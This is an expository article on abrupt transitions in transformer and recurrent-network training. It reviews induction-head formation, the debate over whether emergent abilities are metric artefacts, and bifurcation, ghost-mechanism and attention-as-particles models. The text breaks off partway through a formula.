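# Abrupt transitions in transformer training: bifurcations, singular learning theory and circuit assembly

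## What changes abruptly when a transformer is trained

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, and the prediction error, or loss, falls slowly over most of a run. Individual skills often develop less steadily. A model may show almost no sign of a skill for a long stretch (a plateau) and then acquire it within a few per cent of the run or less. The neutral term for this is an abrupt transition, which means a short stretch of training in which the loss or a skill changes quickly after slow progress. Many researchers call it a "phase transition" or "emergence", terms that imply some theoretical assumptions.

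Explanations for these abrupt changes come from dynamical systems theory, Bayesian statistics, and work that breaks trained networks down into circuits. To compare the explanations, we need to know something about what happens inside a transformer and check which of the reported jumps are real.

### How a transformer computes and learns

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to these vectors. Researchers call the accumulated sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer, leaving out a normalisation step, as

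$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the vectors of all positions after layer $\ell$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the vector at each position a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using three learned matrices. For position $i$ it compares the query with the keys of all positions $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

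$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The head then forms the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. A head whose weight falls almost entirely on the preceding position copies information from each token to its successor. A head with nearly uniform weights blurs the whole context together, which is roughly how heads behave before they have learned anything.

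After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at position $i$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the average surprise at the token that actually follows,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Its unit is the nat; a model that gives the correct token a probability of one half pays 0.69 nats. An optimiser step computes the loss on a small batch of text $\mathcal{B}_t$ and moves the parameters downhill:

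$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t P_t \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t;\mathcal{B}_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $P_t$ is an optional rescaling of the gradient. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses this form to treat training as a dynamical system whose state is the parameter vector.

A recurrent network, an older design for sequences, keeps one state vector and updates it at every token, $s_i = F(s_{i-1}, x_i)$, with the same function $F$ each time, so all information about earlier tokens has to pass through $s$. A transformer has no such state. In a forward pass (one run of a text through the layers), position $i$ receives the previous layer's outputs at earlier positions through attention, and no layer passes a running result from one position to the next. Computation does repeat from layer to layer, but each layer has its own weights,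 and Farid gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers, too few for concepts that concern long-run behaviour. When a model generates text, each new token is added to the input, so the output does feed back, and information about earlier steps is kept in the growing text. "The state" of a transformer can therefore mean the parameters during training, the vectors passing through the layers, or the text so far, and an argument about one of these does not automatically hold for the others.

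### A bump in the loss curve

Much of the discussion of abrupt transitions in transformers goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022). They followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models up to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They studied in-context learning in the broad sense that a model predicts later tokens of a text better than early ones because it has more context. They measured it as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts.

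This gap stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, widened abruptly to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and then hardly changed. For the large models, the increase took one or two per cent of the run. The final gap was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one, which Olsson and colleagues listed as an unexplained curiosity.

On repeated sequences of random tokens, they then measured what share of its attention each head gave to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one (the prefix-matching score). A head that scores high and also raises the probability of the token it attends to is an induction head. After A B ... A, it raises the probability of B, relying on a head in an earlier layer. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also had a small bump there, the only place where the curve steepened again after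 it had begun to flatten. The loss on individual tokens is consistent with this. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

One-layer models showed none of these changes. An induction head needs the output of an earlier head, and in a one-layer model there is no earlier head. To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues gave each head a learned number $\alpha$ that blends the key at each position with the key at the position before,

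$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}, \qquad 0 \le \sigma(\alpha) \le 1,$$

so that one layer suffices. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than their ordinary counterparts. The experiment also helps against a more mundane suspicion. In the small models the change came between 1 and 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still ramping up until 1.5 billion. The ordinary one-layer models trained on the same schedule, though, and had no bump.

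Olsson and colleagues called the event a "phase change", loosely comparing it to melting ice, because coarse quantities such as the loss and the fine structure of the heads change at the same time. None of these measurements establishes a phase transition in the sense used in physics, and they did not argue otherwise. They also left open the possibility that the models at this point learn to combine layers in general, and that induction heads are only one of the results. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, but for the large models the evidence was only correlational.

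### How a plot can mislead

How abrupt a change looks depends partly on the plot's time axis. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same width, so a change from 50 to 100 billion tokens looks as narrow as one from 1 to 2 billion. Olsson and colleagues use such an axis in most of their plots for the large models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each of these models, taken at doubling intervals, so only about one falls inside the transition, and a steady rise would be hard to tell from a jump. The small models provide much better evidence because they have 200 snapshots each, one every 50 million tokens, with about 40 inside the transition.

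If optimiser steps grow larger for a while, learning looks compressed when plotted against step count. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which studies models that learn grammar by filling in masked words, checks for this by replotting the transition against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they have travelled. The transition stays abrupt on all three axes.

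Averaging over tokens mostly has the opposite effect and hides transitions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that many S-shaped drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. They split the change in loss on each example into contributions from separate directions in parameter space, then grouped the examples whose contributions fell at the same time. For a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by the plain loss recovered only the positions of the digits, while grouping by the separate contributions also recovered the skill of carrying. But an aggregate can also change more abruptly than its parts. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and only their summed effect changed quickly.

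### Are emergent skills artefacts of the metric?

The most debated of these worries is that an abrupt change may come from the metric. Suppose a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and a benchmark records a pass only above some threshold. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score is continuous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, presents this as the simplest case in its treatment of emergence.

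In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* turned this into a general challenge to the claim that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly and unpredictably in large ones. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha<0$. The probability of a correct token is then $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which also changes smoothly. If a task requires $L$ correct tokens in a row, and errors are roughly independent, accuracy is about $p^L$. With $L=5$, increasing $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3 to 59 per cent.

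The data that Schaeffer and colleagues examined largely supported the view that emergent abilities appear abrupt because of how they are measured. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that an earlier annotation had found in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. On arithmetic, the GPT-3 family's jumps became smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models were already above chance.

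Wei, a co-author of the paper that defined the term, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want, since 37 is not a partly correct answer to 15 + 23. He added that on one task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a kink. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the formula for spotting emergence in the BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the range of the scores by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get a value of 8.5, which is below the cut-off even though the last step is a clear jump.

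Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their task performance against pretraining loss. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each, the models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold. As the loss fell further, performance improved gradually. This is good evidence that the plateau ends at a definite loss, but weaker evidence that performance jumps there.

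Most curves of performance against model size also rest on only one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. The clusters remained when the group replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, while the most common outcome switched from failure to success. With only one run per size, a gradual change in the probability of success can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability. This complicates both camps' positions, because an individual run really does succeed or fail, but there need not be a particular size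 at which the skill becomes learnable.

The relevant evidence for abrupt transitions during training comes from following single runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia, a family of open models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then leapt between neighbouring checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the leap varied between seeds, and in some small models it never happened. Probability is continuous but does not rise linearly with the model's score for a token, so a steadily growing score for the correct token would by itself produce an S-shaped curve. An intervention makes the result more convincing. When Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later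 checkpoint's attention patterns on the earlier one, they recovered most of the gain, so something in the attention heads had changed between the two.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric explains some reported cases, but that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during single runs. They consider it an open problem which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. Their position seems right. The mirage argument seriously weakens claims about benchmark scores across model sizes. It has little force against the induction bump, because the bump appears in the per-token loss, whose smoothness is a premise of the argument.

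### Three readings of a transition

The circuit interpretation is the closest to what Olsson's group saw. Barez and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a part of the model's computational graph, made up of components such as heads and MLPs and the information that flows between them. On this interpretation, a skill appears abruptly because its components are of little use until they work together. Researchers taking this approach study the computation inside the model at a given checkpoint. They can identify the heads that changed, but this does not by itself explain why gradient descent took so long to change them.

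Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, starts from the fact that many different parameter settings compute the same function. It studies the posterior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings given $n$ training samples. When $n$ is small, a region of simple solutions can hold most of the probability even if it fits the data less well than a more complex region, then lose it to that region as $n$ grows. The local learning coefficient measures how simple a region is. Because $n$ counts samples, not optimiser steps, applying the theory to a single training run requires a further argument.

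The dynamical reading treats training as a system with a state, the parameter vector, and a rule that updates it. A plateau may then be a slow passage near a point where the gradient vanishes. The term "bifurcation" is narrower and refers to a qualitative change in a system's long-run behaviour as a control parameter varies. Farid applies it to a spike in the loss only where some parameter demonstrably crosses a stability threshold. In a recurrent network, a state evolves under fixed weights while the network reads, and training slowly varies those weights. The weights are therefore the control parameters, and the state's dynamics would bifurcate.

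## Bifurcations in the training of recurrent networks

When researchers say that a recurrent network bifurcates during training, they normally mean that the dynamics of its activity bifurcate, with the weights as control parameters.

### Fixed points and two basic bifurcations

In the simplest case, a system's state is a single number $x$ that changes at rate $\dot x = f(x,r)$, where $r$ is the only control parameter. A fixed point is a value $x^*$ at which $f(x^*,r)=0$, so a system that starts there stays there. It is stable if small displacements die out, which happens when the slope of $f$ at $x^*$ is negative, and unstable if they grow. With many variables, the eigenvalues of the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) replace the slope. A fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and it is a saddle if it attracts in some directions and repels in others.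 For networks that update in discrete steps, $x_{t+1}=F(x_t)$, a fixed point satisfies $F(x^*)=x^*$, and stability requires all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of $F$ to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. A stable fixed point is the simplest attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin.

As $r$ varies, a fixed point usually just moves. At a bifurcation, fixed points appear, vanish or change stability, or some other long-run behaviour such as a cycle does. Close to such a value of $r$, the relevant part of a complicated system often behaves like a short standard equation, its normal form. For the saddle-node bifurcation this is

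$$\dot x = r + x^2 .$$

When $r$ is negative there are two fixed points, at $\pm\sqrt{-r}$. The slope of $r + x^2$ is $2x$, so the lower point is stable and the upper one unstable. As $r$ rises, they approach each other, merge at $r=0$, and vanish for positive $r$. Lowering $r$ through zero creates the pair. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle-node bifurcation* defines the general case as two equilibria colliding and disappearing when a single eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches zero.

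The pitchfork bifurcation has the normal form

$$\dot x = r x - x^3 .$$

Here $x=0$ is always a fixed point. While $r$ is negative, it is stable and is the only fixed point. When $r$ becomes positive, it loses stability and two stable fixed points appear at $\pm\sqrt r$. Pitchforks are typical of systems with a mirror symmetry, such as this one, where replacing $x$ by $-x$ leaves the equation unchanged.

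Even a network of one neuron that feeds back on itself, $\dot x = -x + \tanh(wx)$, has a pitchfork bifurcation. It occurs at $w=1$, because the right-hand side is roughly $(w-1)x - w^3x^3/3$ for small $x$. When $w<1$, any activity dies away. When $w=2$, the activity settles at about 0.96 or −0.96, depending on its initial sign, so the network stores one bit. A recurrent network at any training step is a dynamical system of this sort, with its own fixed points and basins of attraction, and training moves it through a family of such systems.

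### What varies when a network learns

This description hides a difficulty, which Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, set out. A Hopfield network stores patterns as attractors: started from a distorted version of a pattern, its activity runs to the attractor that represents it. Theirs learns by a Hebbian rule, which moves each connection towards the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. Activity and weights obey

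$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + g\sum_j F(\omega_{ij})F(x_j) + A\,I_i(t), \qquad \frac{d\omega_{ij}}{dt} = \frac{1}{B}\bigl(-\omega_{ij}+F(x_i)F(x_j)\bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $\omega_{ij}$ a weight, $I_i(t)$ the training pattern currently applied and $F$ a smooth S-shaped function. The weights change according to an equation of their own, so they belong to the state of the whole system. The only parameters left are the constants $g$, $A$ and $B$. They keep the same values throughout, and a system with fixed parameters has no bifurcations.

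To get around this, Essex and colleagues separate two times. They stop the training at time $t$, freeze the weights at the values they have reached, remove the input, and let the activity evolve in a new time $t'$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt'} = -x_i + g\sum_j F(\omega_{ij}(t))\,F(x_j).$$

In this second system, $t$ is an ordinary control parameter. The network has 81 neurons and 3,240 distinct weights, far too many to map all its bifurcations, but training follows a single path through weight space, and $t$ marks the position along it. A bifurcation during learning is a point where this path crosses a surface on which the fixed points of the frozen network change. The method works in principle for any recurrent network and any learning rule. It needs a state that evolves under fixed weights, so using it on a transformer would require finding such a state first.

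Essex and colleagues trained the network on six random patterns, showing each for 12 time units and repeating the cycle until $t=6000$. The initial weights were close to zero, so the frozen network had one attractor, at zero activity, and no memories. They followed the fixed points as $t$ increased and switched to a new set of patterns after $t=6000$.

| Training time $t$ | Bifurcation | Effect on the attractors |
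|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | pitchfork at zero activity | one becomes two |
| 22.9 | one pair of saddle-nodes | two become four |
| 35.9 | two pairs of saddle-nodes | four become eight |
| 509 | one pair of saddle-nodes | two vanish |
| 522 | one pair of saddle-nodes | two appear |
| 6065 (new patterns) | one pair of saddle-nodes | two vanish, one of them a memory of an old pattern |

The saddle-node bifurcations come in pairs because the equations are symmetric under a change of sign. This symmetry may also explain false memories, since a single pattern creates two or more attractors at once, and the extra ones need not correspond to anything the network was shown. After training on the first set, the network had eight attractors, five associated with training patterns and three spurious. After training on another set with the same statistics, it had a separate attractor for each of the six patterns.

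The event at 6065 is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network starts on a new task. Essex and colleagues observed the attractor approach a saddle, collide with it and disappear within about one time unit, while the weights changed only slightly. They argue that forgetting within a single task has the same cause. For a network of three neurons, whose three weights can be plotted in three dimensions, the evidence is complete: the weights leave the region without memories at about $t=48$, return to it at 52 and leave it again at 79. For the large network, they computed only one cross-section of one bifurcation surface. The claim that its weights repeatedly cross the same surfaces in both directions is an inference from how much the weights oscillate and how close together the surfaces seem to lie.

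Essex and colleagues criticize looser uses of the word "bifurcation". Their main example is *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Haputhanthri and colleagues. It found that networks trained on short-term memory tasks go through an accuracy plateau followed by rapid learning, and attributed the change to "high-dimensional bifurcations". According to Essex and colleagues, the paper redefines a bifurcation as a qualitative change in the arrangement of slow points, detects it by a sudden change in the loss, and does not classify the attractors involved. They also object that the number of training epochs is discrete, whereas a control parameter must vary continuously.

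The objection to using the loss to detect bifurcations is strong, because a jump in the loss cannot be evidence for the bifurcation that is supposed to explain it. The objection about epochs is weaker. If a network has one attractor at one checkpoint and two at the next, every continuous path between the two sets of weights contains a bifurcation, although its type and exact position depend on the path. A later preprint by much the same group (Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues) uses the more neutral term "geometric restructuring".

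### Gradients near a bifurcation

To see how bifurcations affect a loss curve, we need networks trained by gradient descent, because the Hebbian learning in the Hopfield experiment does not minimise a loss. Doya noted in 1992 that even a network with a single unit can pass through a saddle-node bifurcation as training adjusts it. The output then changes discontinuously, and the target may become unreachable. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues recount this history and prove a direct link between some bifurcations and the gradient, after earlier attempts to find one had given mixed results.

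Their networks are piecewise linear:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\max(z_{t-1},0) + h .$$

With $M$ units, the state space divides into $2^M$ regions, and the map is linear within each. This piecewise linearity makes it possible to calculate fixed points and cycles exactly. It also permits types of bifurcation that smooth systems do not have.

In a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the norm of the loss gradient then tends to infinity for every starting state in the basin. A single unit with positive activity, governed by $z_t = a z_{t-1} + h$, illustrates why. Its fixed point is $h/(1-a)$, and the sensitivity of that point to the weight $a$ is $h/(1-a)^2$. With $h=1$, raising $a$ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the fixed point from 10 to 100 and increases the sensitivity from 100 to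 10,000. An optimiser step of ordinary size can then move the network far from where it was.

A border-collision bifurcation occurs when a fixed point or cycle meets the boundary between two linear regions and changes character or disappears. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero in this case. The same holds for a degenerate flip of a fixed point, where an eigenvalue reaches −1, because it always coincides with the border collision of a two-step cycle. A bifurcation can therefore produce a cliff in the loss or leave the optimiser with no gradient to follow.

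To find these events in larger networks, the group wrote a search algorithm that locates fixed points and cycles without checking every region. They applied it to a 272-parameter network learning to reproduce the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. The loss curve had several steep jumps, and the one they examined was a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Shortly before it, the network's output closely resembled the recording; at the bifurcation, its activity diverged to minus infinity. This is good evidence that bifurcations occur in gradient training and have large effects. But here the loss rose and the network lost a skill, the opposite of what happens at the end of a plateau.

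Generalised teacher forcing can prevent some of these events. During training, it mixes the network's own state with a state estimated from the data, in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If $s$, the sum of the norms of $A$ and $W$, exceeds 1, any $\alpha$ between $1-1/s$ and 1 rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation, the only type the proof covers. With $s=2$, for example, this guarantee requires more than half of the state to come from the data. The mixing multiplies a disturbance's growth factor per step by $1-\alpha$, which keeps the factor below 1 when $\alpha$ is above the threshold. In a demonstration on a simple cycle, $\alpha=0.1$ was enough to make a jagged loss curve smooth.

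Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, explain how a bifurcation can also make the loss drop. In discrete time the pitchfork is $x_{t+1} = (1+r)x_t - x_t^3$. While $x$ is small, $x_t \approx (1+r)^t x_0$, so a small change in $r$ changes $x_t$ by about $t(1+r)^{t-1}x_0$ times that change. After 25 steps, this factor is $25x_0$ at the bifurcation, $r=0$, but less than two millionths of $x_0$ at $r=-0.5$, where disturbances halve at each step. The effects of a parameter change accumulate near the bifurcation because the system barely damps them.

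In a large network this amplification affects only the few directions of activity involved in the bifurcation, a single one in the case of a saddle-node or pitchfork. If $\phi$ is the resulting change in activity over time, and $a_m$ measures how strongly the error on part $m$ of the task overlaps with $\phi$, then gradient descent changes the loss on that part at the rate

$$\frac{dL_m}{ds} \approx -c\,a_m\sum_k a_k ,$$

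with $c$ a positive constant and $s$ the training time. A part of the task improves rapidly if its overlap has the same sign as the sum. It gets worse if the sign is opposite, and it hardly changes if the overlap is zero. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this "tunnel vision".

Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested the formula on a network that had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and follow a closed orbit from others. The loss on the fixed points dropped abruptly at a bifurcation near step 8,800, while the loss on the orbit rose and stayed high for much longer. The formula correctly predicted the direction of most of the main changes, but it assumes one dominant bifurcation and failed where several effects overlapped. They also warn that not every jump in the loss is a bifurcation, because slow regions of state space can produce a similar amplification without one.

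### The ghost of a saddle-node

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, work out a model in which learning is abrupt although no bifurcation takes place. It uses the saddle-node equation $\dot x = r + x^2$ with $r$ slightly above zero. The two fixed points have already merged and vanished, but near $x=0$ the state still moves at a speed of only about $r$. This slow region is the ghost. Starting from $x=0$, separating the variables gives

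$$t=\int_0^{x}\frac{du}{r+u^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\arctan\frac{x}{\sqrt r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t)=\sqrt r\,\tan(\sqrt r\,t).$$

The solution escapes to infinity at $t_{\mathrm{esc}}=\pi/(2\sqrt r)$. This is 15.7 time units for $r=0.01$ and 157 for $r=0.0001$, so making $r$ a hundred times smaller makes the delay ten times longer. In a real network, other terms take over once $x$ is large, so the infinity has no physical meaning. But the equation describes the slow region well, and the solution spends nearly all of its time there.

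A ghost can therefore act as a timer. In the task that Dinc and colleagues study, the output must be 0 until time $T$ and 1 from $T$ to $2T$, and the only thing to learn is $r$. In the simplest version, the output switches from 0 to 1 at the moment of escape. If the escape comes too early, the output is wrong from then until $T$. If it comes late, the output is wrong from $T$ until the escape, and if it has not come by $2T$, the whole second half is wrong. The loss is the total time spent on the wrong output:

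$$L(r)=\begin{cases}\left|\,T-\dfrac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}\,\right| & \text{if } r\ge r^*/4,\\[2mm] T & \text{if } r< r^*/4,\end{cases}\qquad r^*=\frac{\pi^2}{4T^2}.$$

At $r^*$ the state escapes at exactly $T$ and the loss is zero. For $T=100$, $r^*$ is about 0.00025.

Suppose training starts at ten times that value. The state then escapes after 32 time units, which is 68 units too early. Above $r^*$ the slope of the loss is $\pi/(4r^{3/2})$, about 32 times smaller at the start than near $r^*$. Each gradient step lowers $r$ slightly, which makes the next step larger. If the steps are small, $r^{5/2}$ falls at a constant rate, and with a learning rate of $10^{-10}$ training reaches $r^*$ after about 1,500 steps. After half of those steps, the loss has fallen only from 68 to 64. After nine tenths it is still 50, and over the last tenth it drops to zero. In the simulation that Dinc and colleagues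 ran with these settings, the loss fell abruptly at around step 1,500.

Throughout this run $r$ stays positive, so the system has no fixed points before or after the drop. The abrupt transition therefore happens beside a bifurcation, on the side where there are no fixed points. The ghost slows the activity within a single trial, whereas the plateau in training lasts many trials and occurs early, when $r$ is large and there is hardly any ghost. The plateau comes from the shape of the loss, because while the delay is short, changing $r$ barely lengthens it.

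The same shape makes the solution hard to hold. The loss has a sharp V at $r^*$, with slopes of $\pm 2T^3/\pi^2$ on the two sides, so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate oscillates around the minimum. If a single step is large enough to carry $r$ from $r^*$ down to $r^*/4$, the state no longer escapes within the trial. This gives a critical learning rate of

$$\eta^*=\frac{3\pi^4}{32\,T^5},$$

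or about $9\times10^{-10}$ for $T=100$, and simulated training did break down at this value. Doubling the delay makes the critical rate 32 times smaller, or 16 times if the loss is averaged over the trial.

Dinc and colleagues call the region below $r^*/4$ the no-learning zone. There the output is 0 for the whole trial and a small change in $r$ does not alter it, so the gradient is zero. The edge of the zone is at positive $r$, so in this model even this failure to learn does not require a bifurcation. The gradient is exactly zero only because the output switches abruptly between 0 and 1. With a smoother output, some gradient remains and training can recover.

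### Ghosts in trained networks

Dinc and colleagues show that activity near a ghost reduces to the same equation, with one adjustable number, in any number of dimensions, provided that all directions except the slow one are stable, so that nearby states converge on it. Whether training produces such regions in networks with thousands of weights has to be tested empirically. They began with networks of 100 neurons whose weight matrix has rank one, so a single variable describes the activity the neurons exchange. This variable can be plotted against its own speed after every epoch.

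On the timing task, the loss of such a network dropped abruptly as a ghost formed. The network had exactly one fixed point within the examined range after every epoch, so it learned without a bifurcation, as in the model. At a higher learning rate, however, it went through a saddle-node bifurcation. The activity then got caught at a new fixed point, the output stayed at 0 and the gradient practically vanished. Unlike the model, the network eventually stopped oscillating around the minimum, because it could also sharpen the curvature of the flow around the ghost, which is fixed in the model.

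More demanding tasks involved a mixture of mechanisms. A rank-two network had to remember which of two cues it had seen and report it after a delay. Its loss fell steeply twice. At the first drop, a bifurcation gave the network two attractors, one for each answer, and it began to answer correctly but too soon. At the second drop, two ghosts formed, one for each cue, and delayed the answers. In a network with unrestricted rank, the steepest learning on the same task occurred within about 200 epochs and coincided with the appearance of two new fixed points. The ghost formed later, when the loss was falling gradually. The experiments therefore confirm that trained networks develop ghosts, but support them as the explanation for only some of the abrupt drops in loss.

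The predicted failures also occurred in unrestricted networks. These had a critical learning rate on the timing task, though it was nearly a hundred times higher than for rank-one networks, and they got stuck with vanishing gradients on the memory tasks. In one such stuck network that Dinc and colleagues examined, most neurons were well within their responsive range, which is evidence against the usual explanation that saturated neurons block the gradient. In support of their own account, they made the output less steep in 48 stuck rank-one networks, so that it no longer gave a confident 0, and the networks learned the task again. The same intervention improved accuracy in unrestricted networks, but making the output too flat prevented lasting learning.

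Networks can also bridge a delay without a ghost. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, found that networks use either regions of slow points or limit cycles, which are closed orbits that attract the activity and keep it circulating indefinitely. The published version draws on about 80,000 trained networks. For slow points, their analysis again gives a critical learning rate that falls steeply as the delay grows, scaling as the inverse of the delay raised to a power between four and five. In their example networks, low learning rates led to slow points and higher ones to limit cycles. A small change to the task, requiring the network to end its response and wait for 30 milliseconds, also made limit cycles more common.

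One rank-two network changed its mechanism during training. After the first steep drop in its loss, it used a line of slow points to delay its answer. The line later bent into a curve, and with further training a limit cycle replaced the curve. A limit cycle is a new attractor, so this network did go through a bifurcation, but only after the first drop in the loss.

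## What could bifurcate in a transformer

We can study a recurrent network by freezing its weights and following its activity because its state evolves by the same rule at every step. In a transformer, several things change step by step, so anyone who claims that one of them bifurcates has to specify its state, the time in which that state evolves, and the control parameter that stays fixed as it evolves. Farid separates layer time, generation time and training time. Another candidate is a probe, a small statistical model outside the network that researchers attach to its hidden vectors.

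| Candidate | State | Time | Control parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | vectors at all positions | layers | strength and sharpness of attention; across training, the weights |
| Text generation | the text so far | generated tokens | sampling temperature; across training, the weights |
| Training | all the weights | optimiser steps | learning rate |
| Attached probe | the probe's cluster centres | optimiser steps | the probe's precision relative to the spread of the hidden vectors |

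Farid classifies fifteen concepts of nonlinear dynamics by whether their correspondence to transformers, in each of the three kinds of time, is proved in a model, measured in trained networks or only conjectured. For training time, Farid lists two-step oscillations of gradient descent as proved and the formation of induction heads as a measured phase transition. The evidence for that phase transition is the bump that Olsson's group observed, which shows an abrupt change but does not show a parameter crossing a threshold. Farid found no studies of period doubling, ghosts or phase transitions in layer time, but mathematicians have proved that phase transitions occur there in an idealised transformer with infinitely many layers.

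### Layer time: tokens as interacting particles

Attention moves each token's vector towards a weighted average of the others, and similar vectors get more weight. If normalisation keeps all vectors at the same length, the tokens behave like particles on a sphere that attract one another. In the simplest version they live on a circle, and an angle $\theta_i$ describes each of the $N$ tokens:

$$d\theta_i = -\frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB_i .$$

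The sum pulls token $i$ towards the others, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the pull on tokens that are already close. The random kicks $dB_i$ represent the MLPs, and $\kappa$ is the strength of attraction relative to this noise. *On the Structure of Stationary Solutions to McKean-Vlasov Equations* (Balasubramanian, Banerjee and Rigollet, 2025) analyses the limit of infinitely many tokens, in which a density on the circle replaces the individual angles.

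The uniform density is always stationary, because the pulls from all sides cancel. To find out whether it is stable, add a small ripple $\varepsilon\cos\ell\theta$, where $\ell$ is the number of crests. Noise flattens the ripple and attraction deepens it, which gives

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = \ell^2\left(\frac{\kappa\,I_\ell(\beta)}{\beta}-1\right)\varepsilon ,$$

where $I_\ell$ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that here measures how strongly the attraction acts on a ripple with $\ell$ crests. The ripple with one crest is the first to grow, at

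$$\kappa^*=\frac{\beta}{I_1(\beta)} .$$

The threshold is 1.77 for $\beta=1$ and 0.21 for $\beta=5$. It falls so steeply partly because this version leaves out the usual normalisation of the attention weights, so a larger $\beta$ also strengthens the total pull.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a pitchfork bifurcation occurs at $\kappa^*$, and that its type depends on $\beta$. If the uniform density is set to 1 and $s$ is half the height of the ripple, the new stationary densities lie close to the curve

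$$\kappa \approx \kappa^*\left(1+\frac{s^2}{2}\cdot\frac{I_1(\beta)-2I_2(\beta)}{I_1(\beta)-I_2(\beta)}\right).$$

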